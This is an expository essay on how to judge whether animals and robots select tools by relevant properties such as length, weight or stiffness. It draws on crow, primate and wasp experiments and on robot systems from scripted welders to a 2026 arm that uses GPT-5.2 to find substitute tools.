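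History complicates the verdict further. The arm prefers red because red rods earned rewards in training, and they earned rewards because they were stiff. Stiffness is therefore part of the reason why the arm takes red rods today, even floppy ones. The theories treat this differently:

| Account | What follows for the arm with the red rods |
|---|---|
| Wright | The preference for red is there because it led the arm to stiff rods, so getting stiff rods is its function |
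| Millikan | The preference has no direct function of this kind, unless we count rounds of training as a line of copies |
| Cummins | Colour helps to explain how the arm chooses, and stiffness how it rakes |
| Rubner | In training, stiffness contributed to the goal and colour didn't |
| Mossio and colleagues | Nothing here has a function, because the arm doesn't maintain itself |
| Means-end order and use plans | It depends on whether the arm's plan calls for a stiff rod or a red one |

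Godfrey-Smith shows how Fred Dretske's work extends Wright's idea to learning. Dretske held that an inner state can have the function of indicating something if learning gave it control of a movement because it indicated that thing. Some state in the arm responds to red and starts the grasp. In training, this state indicated redness and stiffness equally well, but the rewards depended on stiffness, which is a reason to say that its function is to indicate stiffness and that it misfires when the red rod is floppy. Someone could reply that the state has only ever responded to red and is working perfectly.

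We can judge what the arm did with a particular rod without settling that dispute. Wright and Dretske explain how the arm came to have its preference, while the second question in the test is about what its choice depends on now. An engineer who wants to know why training produced this arm should mention stiffness. If she wants to know which property the arm chose the rod for, or whether it will still pick suitable rods after somebody paints them, she should look at colour.

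## Judging animal tool use

The engineer can look up how she trained the arm that took red rods, but a biologist who watches a wild monkey choose a stone usually knows little about what the monkey has already learned. Biologists also deal with a wide range of tool users. In *Tool use as adaptation*, Biro, Haslam and Rutz (2013) note that fewer than 1% of animal genera have documented tool users, but that those tool users include sea urchins, spiders, crabs, fish, birds and mammals.

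### Defining tool use

Most definitions describe a relation between three things: an animal, a tool, and a target that the animal affects by means of the tool. A climber who grips a knob of rock isn't using it on anything else, so the rock isn't a tool. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, trace this structure through definitions from the 1960s onwards. They describe the one by Robert Shumaker and colleagues (2011) as the main point of reference today. It sets four conditions:

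- The tool is an object outside the user's body, either loose or attached in a way that still lets the user manipulate it.
- The user employs it to change the form, position or condition of a target more efficiently. The target can be an object, another animal or the user itself.
- The user holds and directly manipulates the tool, during use or beforehand.
- The user is responsible for orienting the tool properly and effectively.

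Shumaker and colleagues wanted their definition of tool use to exclude a rat that presses a lever for food, which some older definitions include. Their definition does include a macaque that holds up an infant as a shield when another macaque charges. Some of the results are odd. Hunting with a spear or a bow is tool use, but hunting with a rifle is classed as construction, alongside nest building, because the hunter doesn't directly manipulate the bullet.

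*Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, by St. Amant and Horton, defines tool use partly by the user's goal. On their account, a tool user controls a freely manipulable external object in order to alter a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction, such as a blow or a scrape, or to mediate the flow of information between itself and its surroundings or other animals.

Goals matter to the definition, as two animals that make much the same movement show. A wasp pounds the ground with a pebble to pack the earth around its nest. A chimpanzee pounds the ground with a nut to open the nut, and happens to flatten the earth too. The wasp is using the pebble as a tool, and the ground is its target. The chimpanzee's target is the nut, and it has no tool. The definition also covers failed attempts. An Egyptian vulture that drops a stone at an egg and misses has still used the stone, just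 as the robot arm used the rope that folded up.

Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed in 2018 to replace tool use with a narrower category, *tooling*. An animal is tooling when it deliberately produces a mechanical effect on a target by grasping an object and controlling how that object meets the target. Throwing a stone isn't tooling, because the animal lets go of the stone before it reaches the target. Fragaszy and Mangalam treat the body and the grasped object as one system with new ways of moving. Someone who picks up a screwdriver can turn a screw, and seems to feel the screw at the tip of the blade instead of the handle in her palm. Researchers can measure such changes and compare them across species.

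Dani and Ramsey think this leaves out too much, and they make tooling one of four kinds of tool use. Their scheme asks whether the animal keeps hold of the object or releases it, and whether the object works by mechanical contact or by changing the flow of information. Three hard cases show where the approaches differ:

| Case | Shumaker and colleagues | St. Amant and Horton | Tooling | Dani and Ramsey |
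|---|---|---|---|---|
| An archerfish spits water at an insect, which falls into the water | Tool use | Tool use, if the water counts as a discrete object | No, because the fish releases the water | Released, mechanical |
| A bird adds a twig to its nest | Construction | Not tool use, because the twig only ends up in a fixed position | Probably not | Not tool use, because there is no separate target |
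| A gorilla checks the depth of a pool with a stick | Disputed | Tool use, for information | No, because the gorilla isn't trying to alter anything | Held, informational |

The gorilla's stick doesn't change the pool, so the case fits Shumaker's definition only if the gorilla's "condition" includes what it knows. Shumaker and colleagues considered adding a sentence to say this, but decided that the definition didn't need it. Dani and Ramsey warn that the observation is isolated and anecdotal, so we should be cautious in interpreting what the gorilla was doing.

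Heersmink (2022), in *Human uniqueness in using tools and artifacts*, criticises definitions of tool use for leaving out nests, beaver dams and termite mounds, which animals make but don't wield. He calls them artefacts, meaning objects or structures that someone has made or modified for a purpose. A bird that picks a springy twig for its nest is choosing a material, possibly for its springiness. So even if nest-building doesn't count as tool use, that isn't evidence that the bird lacks a goal.

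### Why a definition doesn't settle agency

Researchers have deliberately kept definitions like Shumaker's neutral about what goes on inside the user. The replaying arm arguably meets all four conditions, since it holds the long rod, moves the block with it and orients it effectively, although one could dispute whether the arm is responsible for the orientation. St. Amant and Horton's definition excludes the replaying arm, but only because we have already found that it isn't trying to get the block. To apply their definition to a new animal, we would first have to find out its goal. They admit that an observer must infer goals and control, but reply that the older definitions implicitly relied on the same inferences.

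Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment by Teschke and others that tested whether tool use is a sign of intelligence. The experimenters gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, to woodpecker finches that don't, and to small tree finches, a related species that doesn't use tools. They expected the tool users to learn fastest, but the tool users did no better on the physical problems and did better on only one general learning task.

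Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013), in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, compared New Caledonian crows, which habitually use tools, with carrion crows, which don't, and again compared woodpecker finches with small tree finches. The tool users had the predicted advantage among the crows but not among the finches. Non-users sometimes do better. Vervet monkeys, which don't regularly use tools in the wild, outperformed chimpanzees on a task in which food can fall into a trap, according to *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*.

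These experiments show that we can't infer from an animal's tool use that it has a good general understanding of physical problems, but they don't show that the finches lack goals. A finch may be no better than its neighbour at opening a puzzle box and still steer its stick towards a grub. To find out whether it does, we have to look at what it chooses and how it adjusts.

### Choosing by length

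The animal experiment closest to the rod case involved two captive New Caledonian crows, Betty and Abel. Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put food at various distances inside a clear horizontal tube and offered the crows sticks of ten lengths, as Bluff, Weir and colleagues describe in *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*. The crows took a stick that was too short on only 13% of trials, compared with the 45% expected from random choice. In its first 20 trials, each crow took the stick that exactly matched the distance 5 times and the longest stick 10 times. Random choice would give about two of each.

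The preference for the longest stick is very unlikely to be chance, but that stick always reached the food, so a crow could take it without looking at the tube. Exact matches are more revealing but rarer, and a crow choosing at random would get five or more in about 4% of such series. Bluff and colleagues therefore left out every trial in which a crow took the longest stick. In the remaining trials, the shortest stick that each crow chose at a given distance tended to be longer when the food was further away. This suggests that the crows' choices depended on the distance as well as on the sticks.

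Captive gorillas and orangutans took the longer of two tools when the food was distant, but chose at random when it was close. If they had simply liked long tools, they would have preferred the longer one in both cases.

Woodpecker finches did worse on a similar task. Sabine Tebbich and Redouan Bshary gave five birds sticks of five lengths, with food at five distances. All five took short sticks on their first trials, and over the whole experiment the length of the first stick they used didn't correlate with the distance. As the experiment went on, three birds took sticks that were long enough more often than chance. They may have been learning which sticks worked, which is why the first few trials matter so much.

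An animal can also attend to one property of its tools and ignore another. Cockatoos fitted the length of the tools they made to the task but not the width, as the title of *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths* indicates. So anyone reporting that an animal "chooses suitable tools" should say which property the experimenters varied.

### Choosing by weight, flexibility and shape

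Heavy hammer stones are usually large, which makes it hard to tell whether an animal is choosing by weight or by size. In the field experiments reported in *Wild capuchin monkeys adjust stone tools according to changing nut properties*, researchers offered wild capuchins stones in five weight classes, from 50 to 400 grams, half a metre from an anvil with a cashew nut on it. The stones were all the same kind of rock, so the heavier ones were also larger. This design can show whether the monkeys match the stone to the nut, but a monkey that took a heavy stone may have chosen it by size.

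In 2009, Elisabetta Visalberghi and colleagues separated size from weight by giving eight wild capuchins in Brazil a choice of stones that included artificial ones, some large but light and others small but heavy. The monkeys preferred the heavy stones. When they couldn't judge the weight by looking, they moved, lifted or tapped the stones before choosing, much as the robot arm might press a rod against the bench to test whether it bends.

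*Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* reports a similar test, in which chimpanzees chose among hammers that differed in weight but not in size or appearance. They preferred the heavier ones, which cracked nuts with fewer blows. The most proficient chimpanzee, Loi, switched from a lighter hammer to a heavier one twice as often as the reverse. He had cracked nuts before the experiment, which may explain why he was selective from the start. The experiment shows that weight guided the choices, but not whether the chimpanzees understood why weight matters or had just learned that hammers with a certain feel work better.

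In 2025, Alejandra Pascual-Garrido and colleagues reported on the plants that chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania use to fish for termites. Plants that the chimpanzees never used were 175% more rigid than the ones they preferred. A flexible probe is useful because the tunnels in a termite mound wind. But the chimpanzees may not be choosing these plants for their flexibility. They may recognise the right plants by their leaves or smell, or may have learned from their mothers which ones to pick. Offering them stiff and flexible stems from the same species would help to separate these explanations.

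In a report from January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg describe Veronika, a pet cow in Austria who picks up a brush with her mouth and scratches herself with it. They laid the brush down in varying orientations and recorded which end she used on which part of her body. She mostly used the bristles on the thick skin of her back and the smooth handle on softer parts lower down, such as her udder. We can't generalise from one cow to all cattle, but her choice of end seems to have depended on where she was going to scratch.

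### The trap tube

In a 1994 experiment, Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli put food in a clear horizontal tube with a trap in the middle of its floor. A capuchin could push the food out with a stick, but if it pushed from the wrong end, the food fell into the trap. Only one of four capuchins learned to get the food reliably.

The experimenters then turned the tube over, so the trap was in the ceiling and could no longer catch anything. The successful monkey kept pushing the food away from the trap. She may have been following the rule "put the stick in at the end further from the food", which works with the original tube without any reference to the trap.

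The control has a weakness, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Francisco Silva and colleagues found that adult humans also tend to avoid the upside-down trap, although they presumably know that food doesn't fall upwards. A monkey that keeps avoiding the trap may therefore understand it and just have no reason to change a method that works.

Another problem is that primates find it awkward to push food away from themselves. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave ten great apes a trap tube that let them rake the food in as well as push it out. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap when it worked and stopped avoiding it when it didn't. The same three apes failed when they had to push the food. Anyone who had tested them only on pushing could have wrongly concluded that they couldn't take account of the trap.

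### Betty's hook

Betty, a crow, became famous in 2002 for bending a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Her mate had flown off with the hooked wire she needed. At the time, nobody knew of wild crows that bent their tools, so Betty seemed to have invented the method herself. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* notes that children up to the age of five failed a similar task, and that most children succeeded only at eight.

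Later field experiments made this less likely. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the crows deliberately bent some or all of their tools. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled it with the bill. One pushed stems against hard surfaces, and another wedged them upright in holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had hatched in the wild, so she may already have known the technique when she was captured.

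Plant stems spring back, so a crow has to bend one well past the shape it wants. The same effort leaves a much sharper bend in soft wire. Betty may therefore have made her impressive hook by treating wire as if it were a twig.

Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that Betty understood something. In later experiments she learned, over several trials, to bend straight aluminium strips and to straighten U-shaped ones. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) reply in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* that even if she was using an old routine, applying it to a new material and for a new purpose was innovative, since wild crows bend the shaft of a tool that already has a hook.

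Both sides are mainly concerned with whether Betty invented something. Whether she bent the wire to get the bucket is a different question, because an animal can use an old technique for a present goal. Rutz and colleagues identify the control that would have helped most, a task in which Betty didn't need to bend the wire. Bending it anyway would have suggested that she did so whenever she handled wire, while leaving it straight would have been good evidence that she bent it when she needed a hook. She wasn't reported to have tried to bend sticks, skewers or dowels in other experiments, but these were hardly flexible, so this is little evidence of what she would have done with wire.

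The objection that the animals already had the habit applies less to other species. Rutz and colleagues think the most convincing hook-making comes from rooks, which nobody has seen using foraging tools in the wild, though they add that rooks might bend materials when building nests. Orangutans have no reported habit of making hooks in the wild. In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018) tested five captive orangutans and reported that hook-bending arose spontaneously.

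### Inherited routines and the digger wasp

Biologists have long contrasted flexible tool use with *stereotyped* tool use, which appears in much the same form throughout a species and needs little learning. The standard example of stereotyped use is a digger wasp of the genus *Ammophila*, which pounds its burrow closed with a stone. C. Lloyd Morgan thought this behaviour close to rational. Later biologists were less impressed because all members of the species do it in a similar way.

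An even more famous story concerns another digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He did this forty times, and she repeated the inspection each time. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett popularised the story as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

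The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that its tellers usually leave out the findings that don't fit. Fabre himself reported that wasps from another colony stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later studies also gave mixed results, and the wasps in them didn't normally repeat the inspection endlessly.

Even in the popular version, the wasp isn't entirely rigid. She compensates for the disturbance by finding the cricket wherever Fabre has put it and bringing it back to the entrance, but the order of her steps doesn't change. Inspecting the burrow again could also be useful, since something may have entered while she was away. A tester should therefore say which part of the behaviour failed to adjust, instead of calling the whole animal an automaton.

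The same behaviour can also be both inherited and flexible, so the contrast between the two is misleading. Bluff and colleagues hand-reared four New Caledonian crows. Two of them watched people get food with sticks and two never did, but by the age of 79 days all four were using sticks to get food from crevices. Weeks before that, they had been rubbing twigs back and forth against perches, which brought no food. New Caledonian crows therefore seem to inherit the basic technique, but adults can choose a stick to suit the distance to the food.

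Woodpecker finches also inherit a disposition to use tools. Colbourne and Auersperg describe five young finches that learned to lever food upwards in an artificial tree trunk, a technique that wouldn't work in the wild. So we can't infer from a routine's origin how the animal uses it now.

### What the choices show about understanding

Even if an ape chooses the heavy hammer or the long stick, and controls rule out every other property as the basis for its choice, it is still unclear what the ape understands about weight or length. Researchers disagree partly about what would count as understanding these properties. McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill set out the main positions in *Tool Use and Causal Cognition*.

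John Campbell distinguishes intelligent tool use from mere sensitivity to what works. In his example, someone who learns that a gadget opens the curtains, but has no idea how, has learned only that one thing follows another. An intelligent tool user is aware of the tool's *standing properties*, the lasting physical properties such as weight or sharpness that enable it to do the job, and this awareness directly causes the way she handles it. Campbell doesn't require her to reason about these properties or to have a theory of them.

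Georg Goldenberg describes patients with certain kinds of brain damage who try to cut bread by pressing a knife into it without moving the knife back and forth. They may lack this awareness, since someone who was aware of the knife's edge and what it could do presumably wouldn't do that, even if they had never used a knife.

Peacocke, who proposed the account of intention-sensitive movement, argues that even creative tool use does not show that an animal grasps causation, because it could come from rules of the form "to get this result, do that". Such rules can include physical properties, as in "when the stick is rigid, rake with it to get the food". An animal with enough of these rules would choose well in many situations without grasping why they work. In his view, an animal grasps causation only if it takes its success to have an explanation in terms of properties such as heaviness or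 resistance. One sign of this would be surprise on discovering that something else had produced the result.

If Peacocke is right, an experiment that separates weight from size can't show that an animal grasps causation, because the animal could be following the rule "take the heavy one". Campbell's standard is easier to meet. A capuchin that taps stones and then takes the heavy one seems to let weight guide its choice, though we would also want to know whether it strikes differently with a light stone.

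In *A Philosopher Looks at Tool Use and Causal Understanding* (2011), Woodward relates studies of tool use to philosophical theories of causation. According to McCormack and colleagues, he distinguishes causal knowledge of what makes a difference, such as knowing that pulling a stick will move the food, from knowledge of the mechanism, such as how force passes along a rigid stick to the food. On his *interventionist* account, a cause is something you can intervene on to change its effect.

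Woodward argues that an animal could have either kind of knowledge without the other, or have both and fail to connect them. For example, an infant might look longer at an impossible collision, which suggests some knowledge of mechanics, and still reach for the wrong tool. This makes failures hard to interpret. A monkey that pushes food into a trap may not know that things fall into holes, or it may know this and not use it when deciding what to do with the stick. We would need experiments other than tool-use tasks to tell which is true.

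Daniel Povinelli and Derek Penn give the most deflationary reading. They accept that apes can be sensitive to properties such as weight, treat them differently from irrelevant ones, and even reason with them in some sense. But they claim that apes don't ask why an action worked or failed. In one study, an experimenter gave children and chimpanzees wooden blocks to stand upright, including one with a hidden weight that made it fall over. Three-year-olds examined that block to find out what was wrong, while the chimpanzees kept trying to stand it up.

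Amanda Seed and colleagues disagree with Povinelli and Penn, arguing that an animal that represents weight has already gone beyond what it sees, and that apes and some members of the crow family treat useful properties differently from arbitrary ones. McCormack and colleagues point out that the two sides define the simpler explanation differently. Under Seed's definition, an animal at the simpler level can't represent a property such as weight, but under Povinelli and Penn's it can. Part of the dispute is therefore about how abstract a concept has to be, which further experiments on choice may not settle.

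The block study is more relevant to judging action. The chimpanzees persisted, which suggests that they were trying to make the block stand, but in this case they didn't look for the cause of the failure. Povinelli and Penn's reading is a reason not to credit chimpanzees with an explanation of why their tools work, but they can still count as acting if we require only guidance towards a result.

These experiments are also biased against animals. Bluff and colleagues point out that a person who gives a false explanation of why her tool worked still shows that she had some theory, whereas an animal that acts on a false theory fails the test, and we conclude that it has none. They think no adequate non-verbal test for understanding exists, but that ascribing understanding becomes more reasonable as an animal copes with more, and more varied, changes to a task.

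### What transfers to machines

The tester can study a robot arm much as these experimenters studied their animals, with more control. The capuchin experiment shows why she should separate properties that normally go together, as the crossed-property test does with colour and stiffness. It also shows why she should watch what the arm does before it chooses. If the relevant properties aren't visible and the arm lifts or presses the objects first, it may be trying to find out about them. The lifting or pressing could also be part of a fixed routine, so she needs to check whether the results change the arm's choice.

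She should also change the task so that the property no longer matters. The best model is the apes that wanted a long tool only for distant food. If the arm takes the long rod when the block is far away but takes any rod when all of them would reach, it seems to choose the long rod because of the distance. The inverted trap shows a limit of this method, which is that the arm may keep making an old choice when that choice has no disadvantage. The change should therefore put the old choice at a disadvantage, as the partition does for an arm that always takes the long rod.

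Finally, she should make an attempt fail and watch the next one. Suppose the rod with the hidden joint folds during a pull. If the arm repeats the same pull with the same rod, it is doing what the chimpanzees did with the weighted block. If it takes another object at random, it has at least responded to the failure. If it takes a rod of the same length and presses it against the bench before using it, it has responded to the cause of the failure. To check that this isn't a fixed reaction to every failure, she can then cause a different one by giving the arm a rod that is stiff but too short. The arm should then look for a longer rod rather than a stiffer one.

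## Judging robots that choose tools and materials

Robots that use tools differ widely in how much they choose for themselves. On a production line, a programmer has usually decided which tool the robot holds and where it moves, but at least one robot from 2026 works out which properties a tool must have before it looks for one. A choice a programmer made in advance is weak evidence about the robot, so the judge needs to find out whether the programmer or the robot made each choice.

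### Scripted tools

Industrial robots weld, cut and paint with tools, but a human programmer scripts these operations, as Iowa State University's *Autonomous Tool Use and Learning of Tool Affordances by Robots* notes. In the simplest case, a technician bolts a welding torch to the robot's wrist, and the program moves the torch along a stored path. The robot senses only its own joint angles, so if a car door arrives three centimetres too far to the left, the robot welds in the wrong place.

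A factory welding arm that replays a fixed movement may succeed nearly every time, because the factory delivers each door to the same spot. Some welding robots also have a sensor that finds the seam and corrects the path, so they can compensate for a misplaced door. This is some evidence that their movement is directed at the seam, but they still don't choose the torch.

*Robot tool use* (2023), a survey from Yale University, uses the term *non-causal* tool use for a robot programmed to cut pizza with one particular knife, and *causal* tool use for a robot that learns to adjust its movements to different knives. It separates them because only causal tool use requires the robot to understand how its actions, the objects and the effects are related. The survey counts both as tool use, which is a little odd, since it also holds that a tool user should understand the connection between its goal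 and its behaviour, and a scripted robot hardly does.

A robot can also respond to its situation when a person has chosen the tool. According to *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), NASA's humanoid Robonaut responded to a request for a wrench by first deciding whether it already had one in its hand. Its next action could depend on the answer, but the person had already decided that the job needed a wrench.

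### Choosing the movement

*Learning the Affordances of Tools Using a Behavior-Grounded Approach* (Stoytchev, 2008) describes a robot that learned what tools do by trying them. The robot was an arm at a table with a hockey puck and one of five wooden tools: a straight stick, an L-stick, an L-hook, a T-stick or a T-hook. A camera tracked the wrist, the tool and the puck by their colours. Stoytchev had programmed the grasp and a small set of movements by hand. The arm could extend, pull back or slide to either side by two or five inches, and could position its wrist relative to the puck.

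For up to an hour with each tool, the robot made these movements at random. Whenever the puck moved, the program stored the robot's movement, the puck's position relative to the wrist, and where the puck went. It did not store a target position for the puck. Stoytchev calls the result an *affordance table*, after the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object allows someone to do with it.

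Stoytchev then marked a goal region on the table top, and the robot had to bring the puck there. The program chose each movement in four steps:

1. It kept the entries recorded with a tool and a puck of the present colours.
2. It dropped every entry whose prediction had come true half the time or less.
3. It sorted the rest by how close to the goal the puck should end up.
4. From the best fifth, it took the entry that required the least repositioning of the tool.

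The robot succeeded in 69 of 80 trials, which covered every combination of five tools, four goal regions and four starting positions for the puck. It succeeded in all 16 trials with the T-hook but in only 10 of 16 with the straight stick. It never got the puck to the nearest goal with the stick, because that required turning the wrist at an angle before pulling, a movement Stoytchev hadn't given it. The most common failure was pushing the puck out of the tool's reach. The program planned only one move ahead, so it could choose a move that brought the puck closer to the goal but left it where the tool couldn't reach it.

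Stoytchev put the tool in the middle of the table, so the robot didn't select it, and we can't say whether it would have chosen a hook over a stick. But the robot adjusted its movements to the position of the puck and the goal. It also used the same table of outcomes for all four goals, which it had built without any goal. We would therefore expect it to pass a devaluation test, but Stoytchev didn't run one.

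He did test what happens when a tool breaks. The robot learned with the T-hook and then received an L-hook of the same colour, as if one of the T-hook's two hooks had snapped off. The program recognised tools only by colour, so it used the entries for the T-hook, and the robot tried to move the puck with the missing hook. Each entry starts with one success in one use, and the program drops it when its success rate is no longer above half, so a single failure is enough. After several failures the robot turned to the remaining hook, and it brought the puck to the goal in all 16 trials.

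This experiment happens to separate colour from shape, much as the tester separated colour from stiffness. The robot's first movements depended on the colour, and its later ones depended on what the tool actually did. Anyone who looked only at the 16 successes would miss this. The drawback of the quick recovery is that one unlucky slip of the puck is enough to make the program drop a good movement.

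### Choosing the object

In 2022 Keng Peng Tee and colleagues published a method that lets a robot pick out a tool it has never seen, without practising on other tools first. Gowrishankar, who helped develop the idea, explains in *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)* that people seem to recognise some tools by their likeness to a part of the body. A hammer resembles a fist on an arm, and a bowl resembles cupped hands.

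*Robot Olivia's lessons in tool mastery* (A*STAR Research, 2023) describes a robot, Olivia, that first learns to do a task with its own limb, such as pushing something across a table. Its program then uses the limb features that matter for the task as a visual template and looks for an object that matches. The program works out where to grip the object and how to move it without hitting anything. The robot then uses the same controller as for the bare limb, adjusted for the extra length. This lets it slide something across a table with a hammer it has never handled, or drive in a nail with a frying pan.

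Here the robot does choose the object, but the researchers decided in advance that a tool should look like a limb, and they supplied the vision system and the task. A*STAR Research's *Recognizing the right tool for the job* reports that an earlier version of the method could also detect that a task was impossible without a tool, although its makers had defined the hand shapes for it in advance. Detecting the need for a tool is useful evidence, because a robot that takes a stick only when the block is out of reach is acting somewhat like the apes that preferred a long tool only for distant food.

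The method works only for tasks that the robot can already do without a tool. Gowrishankar says that a robot would still have to learn to use a car jack, which lifts a car by a movement quite unlike lifting by hand, or a vacuum cleaner, which does something no hand can do. *Robot tool use* objects that these categories ignore context, since a vacuum cleaner can also be used to rake or hit things. The objection seems right about the categories, but it may not be a serious problem for the method, because the program compares an object with a limb for one task at a time. It could in principle match the vacuum cleaner's tube to an arm when the task is raking.

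Weight is a more serious problem. Samuel Cheong, one of the researchers, says the method relies heavily on three-dimensional vision and can't recognise properties that aren't visible, such as the weight of a hammer. Stiffness is often invisible too. If the rope were stretched straight beside the long rod, the two would have nearly the same shape, and Olivia might take either. A tester could use this pair to find out whether the robot selects for stiffness or only for a shape that stiff things usually have. Neither A\*STAR Research nor Gowrishankar reports such a trial or a success rate.

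### Choosing parts and materials

An arm with only short rods could still rake in the block by joining two of them. In *Tool Macgyvering*, Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019) gave a robot problems of this kind, and believed it was the first physical robot to construct tools. The robot received a *reference tool* as a model, such as a hammer, and had to build a substitute from the available parts. According to The Robot Report, the researchers told the robot which tool to make, and it built hammers, spatulas, scoops, squeegees and screwdrivers.

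The program learned from everyday objects which shapes suit which jobs. For example, it learned that bowls hold liquid because they are concave, and it looks for a concave part when it makes a spoon. It also checks whether the parts will hold together. A later paper with the same main title, *Tool Macgyvering* (2020), explains that the program lines up the parts as they would sit in an ordinary tool of that kind, then looks for ways to attach them there. If a part has no attachment points, the program rules out the combination.

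A robot can attach two parts by pushing one into the other, but only if the material can be pierced. To find out, the robot scans the part with a handheld spectrometer, which measures how strongly a surface reflects different wavelengths of light. Each scan gives 331 numbers, from which a program predicts the class of material. The researchers trained the program on 600 readings each of plastic, wood, metal, paper and foam. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) uses the same instrument to score whether a part's material suits the action.

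A robot with a spectrometer can distinguish a foam block from a wooden one of the same shape and colour, so it has a much better claim than Olivia to be choosing a material for what it is. But identifying the material isn't enough to show that a tool has the property the job needs. A nylon rope and a nylon rod would give similar readings, but only the rod is rigid enough to rake with. *Feature Guided Search* avoids this problem by assuming that all its tools are rigid. It also scores only the material of the working part, so a hammer with a good steel head and a foam handle would get full marks for material.

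*Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* proposes tool construction as one stage of a general "tooling test" for intelligence. In its example, an agent tries to turn a bolt with a wrench, finds the handle too short, and slides a length of pipe over it for more leverage. Nair's robot does something comparable when it joins two parts, but it builds a hammer because someone asked for one, whereas the agent lengthens the wrench because the bolt won't turn. To test whether the robot builds to achieve a result, a researcher could give it a nail and some parts without naming a tool.

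A machine can also choose where to put a material. *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes an excavator, with a shovel and a gripper, that plans and builds walls from irregular local stones without mortar. One of its walls was six metres high, according to innovations-report's *Autonomous excavator constructs a 6-meter-high dry-stone wall*. Laser scanners on the cab map the ground, locate the stones and record their shapes, and the system estimates each stone's weight and centre of gravity. An algorithm then finds the best position for each stone, and the excavator puts it there. It can place 20 to 30 stones before it needs another delivery.

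The excavator's algorithm starts with a stone and searches for a place where it would be useful, rather than starting with a job and searching for an object, as in the rod case. People set the limits of the design, but they couldn't have scripted the individual placements. *Autonomous Dry Stone*, an earlier paper on the excavator, notes that nobody knows the stones' properties when work begins, and that small errors build up as the wall rises and undermine a plan made in advance. A 2023 doctoral thesis with the same title adds that the walls can include rubble from demolished buildings. A finished wall of such varied pieces is therefore better evidence of adjustment than a wall of identical bricks would be.

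A tester could still check which properties of a stone guide its placement by casting two stones of the same shape, one with a lead weight hidden at one end, and seeing whether the excavator places them differently. Like the clamp, a stone that rolls off the heap and gets wedged at the foot of the wall has no role until the algorithm takes account of it and the excavator rests another stone on top.

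### Working out which properties matter

In all these systems, people decided in advance which kinds of property the robot would consider. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, leave more of that choice to the robot, and one of their tasks closely resembles the rod case. Their robot arm could already pull in a toy puck with a toy hockey stick. They took away the stick and offered seven other objects: two crowbars, two canes, a selfie stick, a yoga stick and a curtain hanger.

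The robot's program finds a substitute as follows:

1. It shows a picture of the hockey stick and a description of the task to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, and asks which features of the stick might matter. It asks ten times and keeps the six features with the most votes.
2. An editing program makes three-dimensional models of the stick that differ in one feature at a time, such as the length of the shaft or the angle of the blade.
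3. A simulated robot tries to pull in the puck with each version. If changing a feature changes the rate of success, the program treats the feature as relevant, and it then tests combinations to find the range of values that work.
4. A depth camera views each real object from one side. The program reshapes its model of the stick until it matches the object, and checks whether the relevant features fall within the working range.
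5. The arm lifts the chosen object and estimates its weight from the strain on the joints. If the object is too heavy, the arm stops.

For pulling, the important properties were the shaft's length and thickness, the blade's length and angle, and the weight of the whole stick. The blade's width and thickness made almost no difference.

Akbulut and colleagues used real attempts to establish which objects were suitable. They then gave each method as many guesses as there were suitable objects and counted how many of those objects it found. The percentages measure how well each method selected tools, not how often the robot completed the task. They also set the arm to scoop sweets from a bowl, and a four-legged robot to find something to step on to reach a high shelf.

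| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' program | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 with a picture of the objects | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with three-dimensional models as well | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated trials with a full model of every object | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Each figure for the program and for GPT-5.2 is an average over ten runs. The average and spread for pulling are what we would expect if two of the seven objects worked, and the program found both in eight runs and one in the other two. If so, random guessing would find 29% of the suitable objects on average, and GPT-5.2 on its own did no better. It tended to favour objects that looked suitable but weren't, such as crowbars too heavy for the arm.

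The simulations show which properties affect the result. That alone doesn't show that the robot chooses objects by those properties, as the example of the arm that took red rods illustrates. This robot does, because its program compares real objects with the stick only on the features that passed the simulated trials. Akbulut and colleagues also tested the selection step on 1,000 computer-generated objects, and its predictions became more accurate as they let it use more of the relevant features.

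The program can fail at several points. GPT-5.2 missed about 4% of the relevant features and at first left out the stick's mass. The editing program couldn't make about 14% of the suggested changes. The program can't use friction, because the robot would have to handle an object further to estimate it. Two of the 24 candidate objects across the three tasks behaved differently in reality than in the simulation. A toy shoe was softer than the simulator assumed, and a metal spoon had an unusual distribution of mass.

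The shoe is most relevant to the rod case. Akbulut and colleagues studied rigid objects, and a rope stretched out straight would probably pass every check of shape and weight and fail only when the arm pulled. After a failure, the program either prompts GPT-5.2 for further features and repeats the simulations, or moves on to the next candidate. The rope's failure might therefore lead the program to account for stiffness, if GPT-5.2 suggested it and the simulator could represent a soft stick.

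### Robots run by general-purpose models

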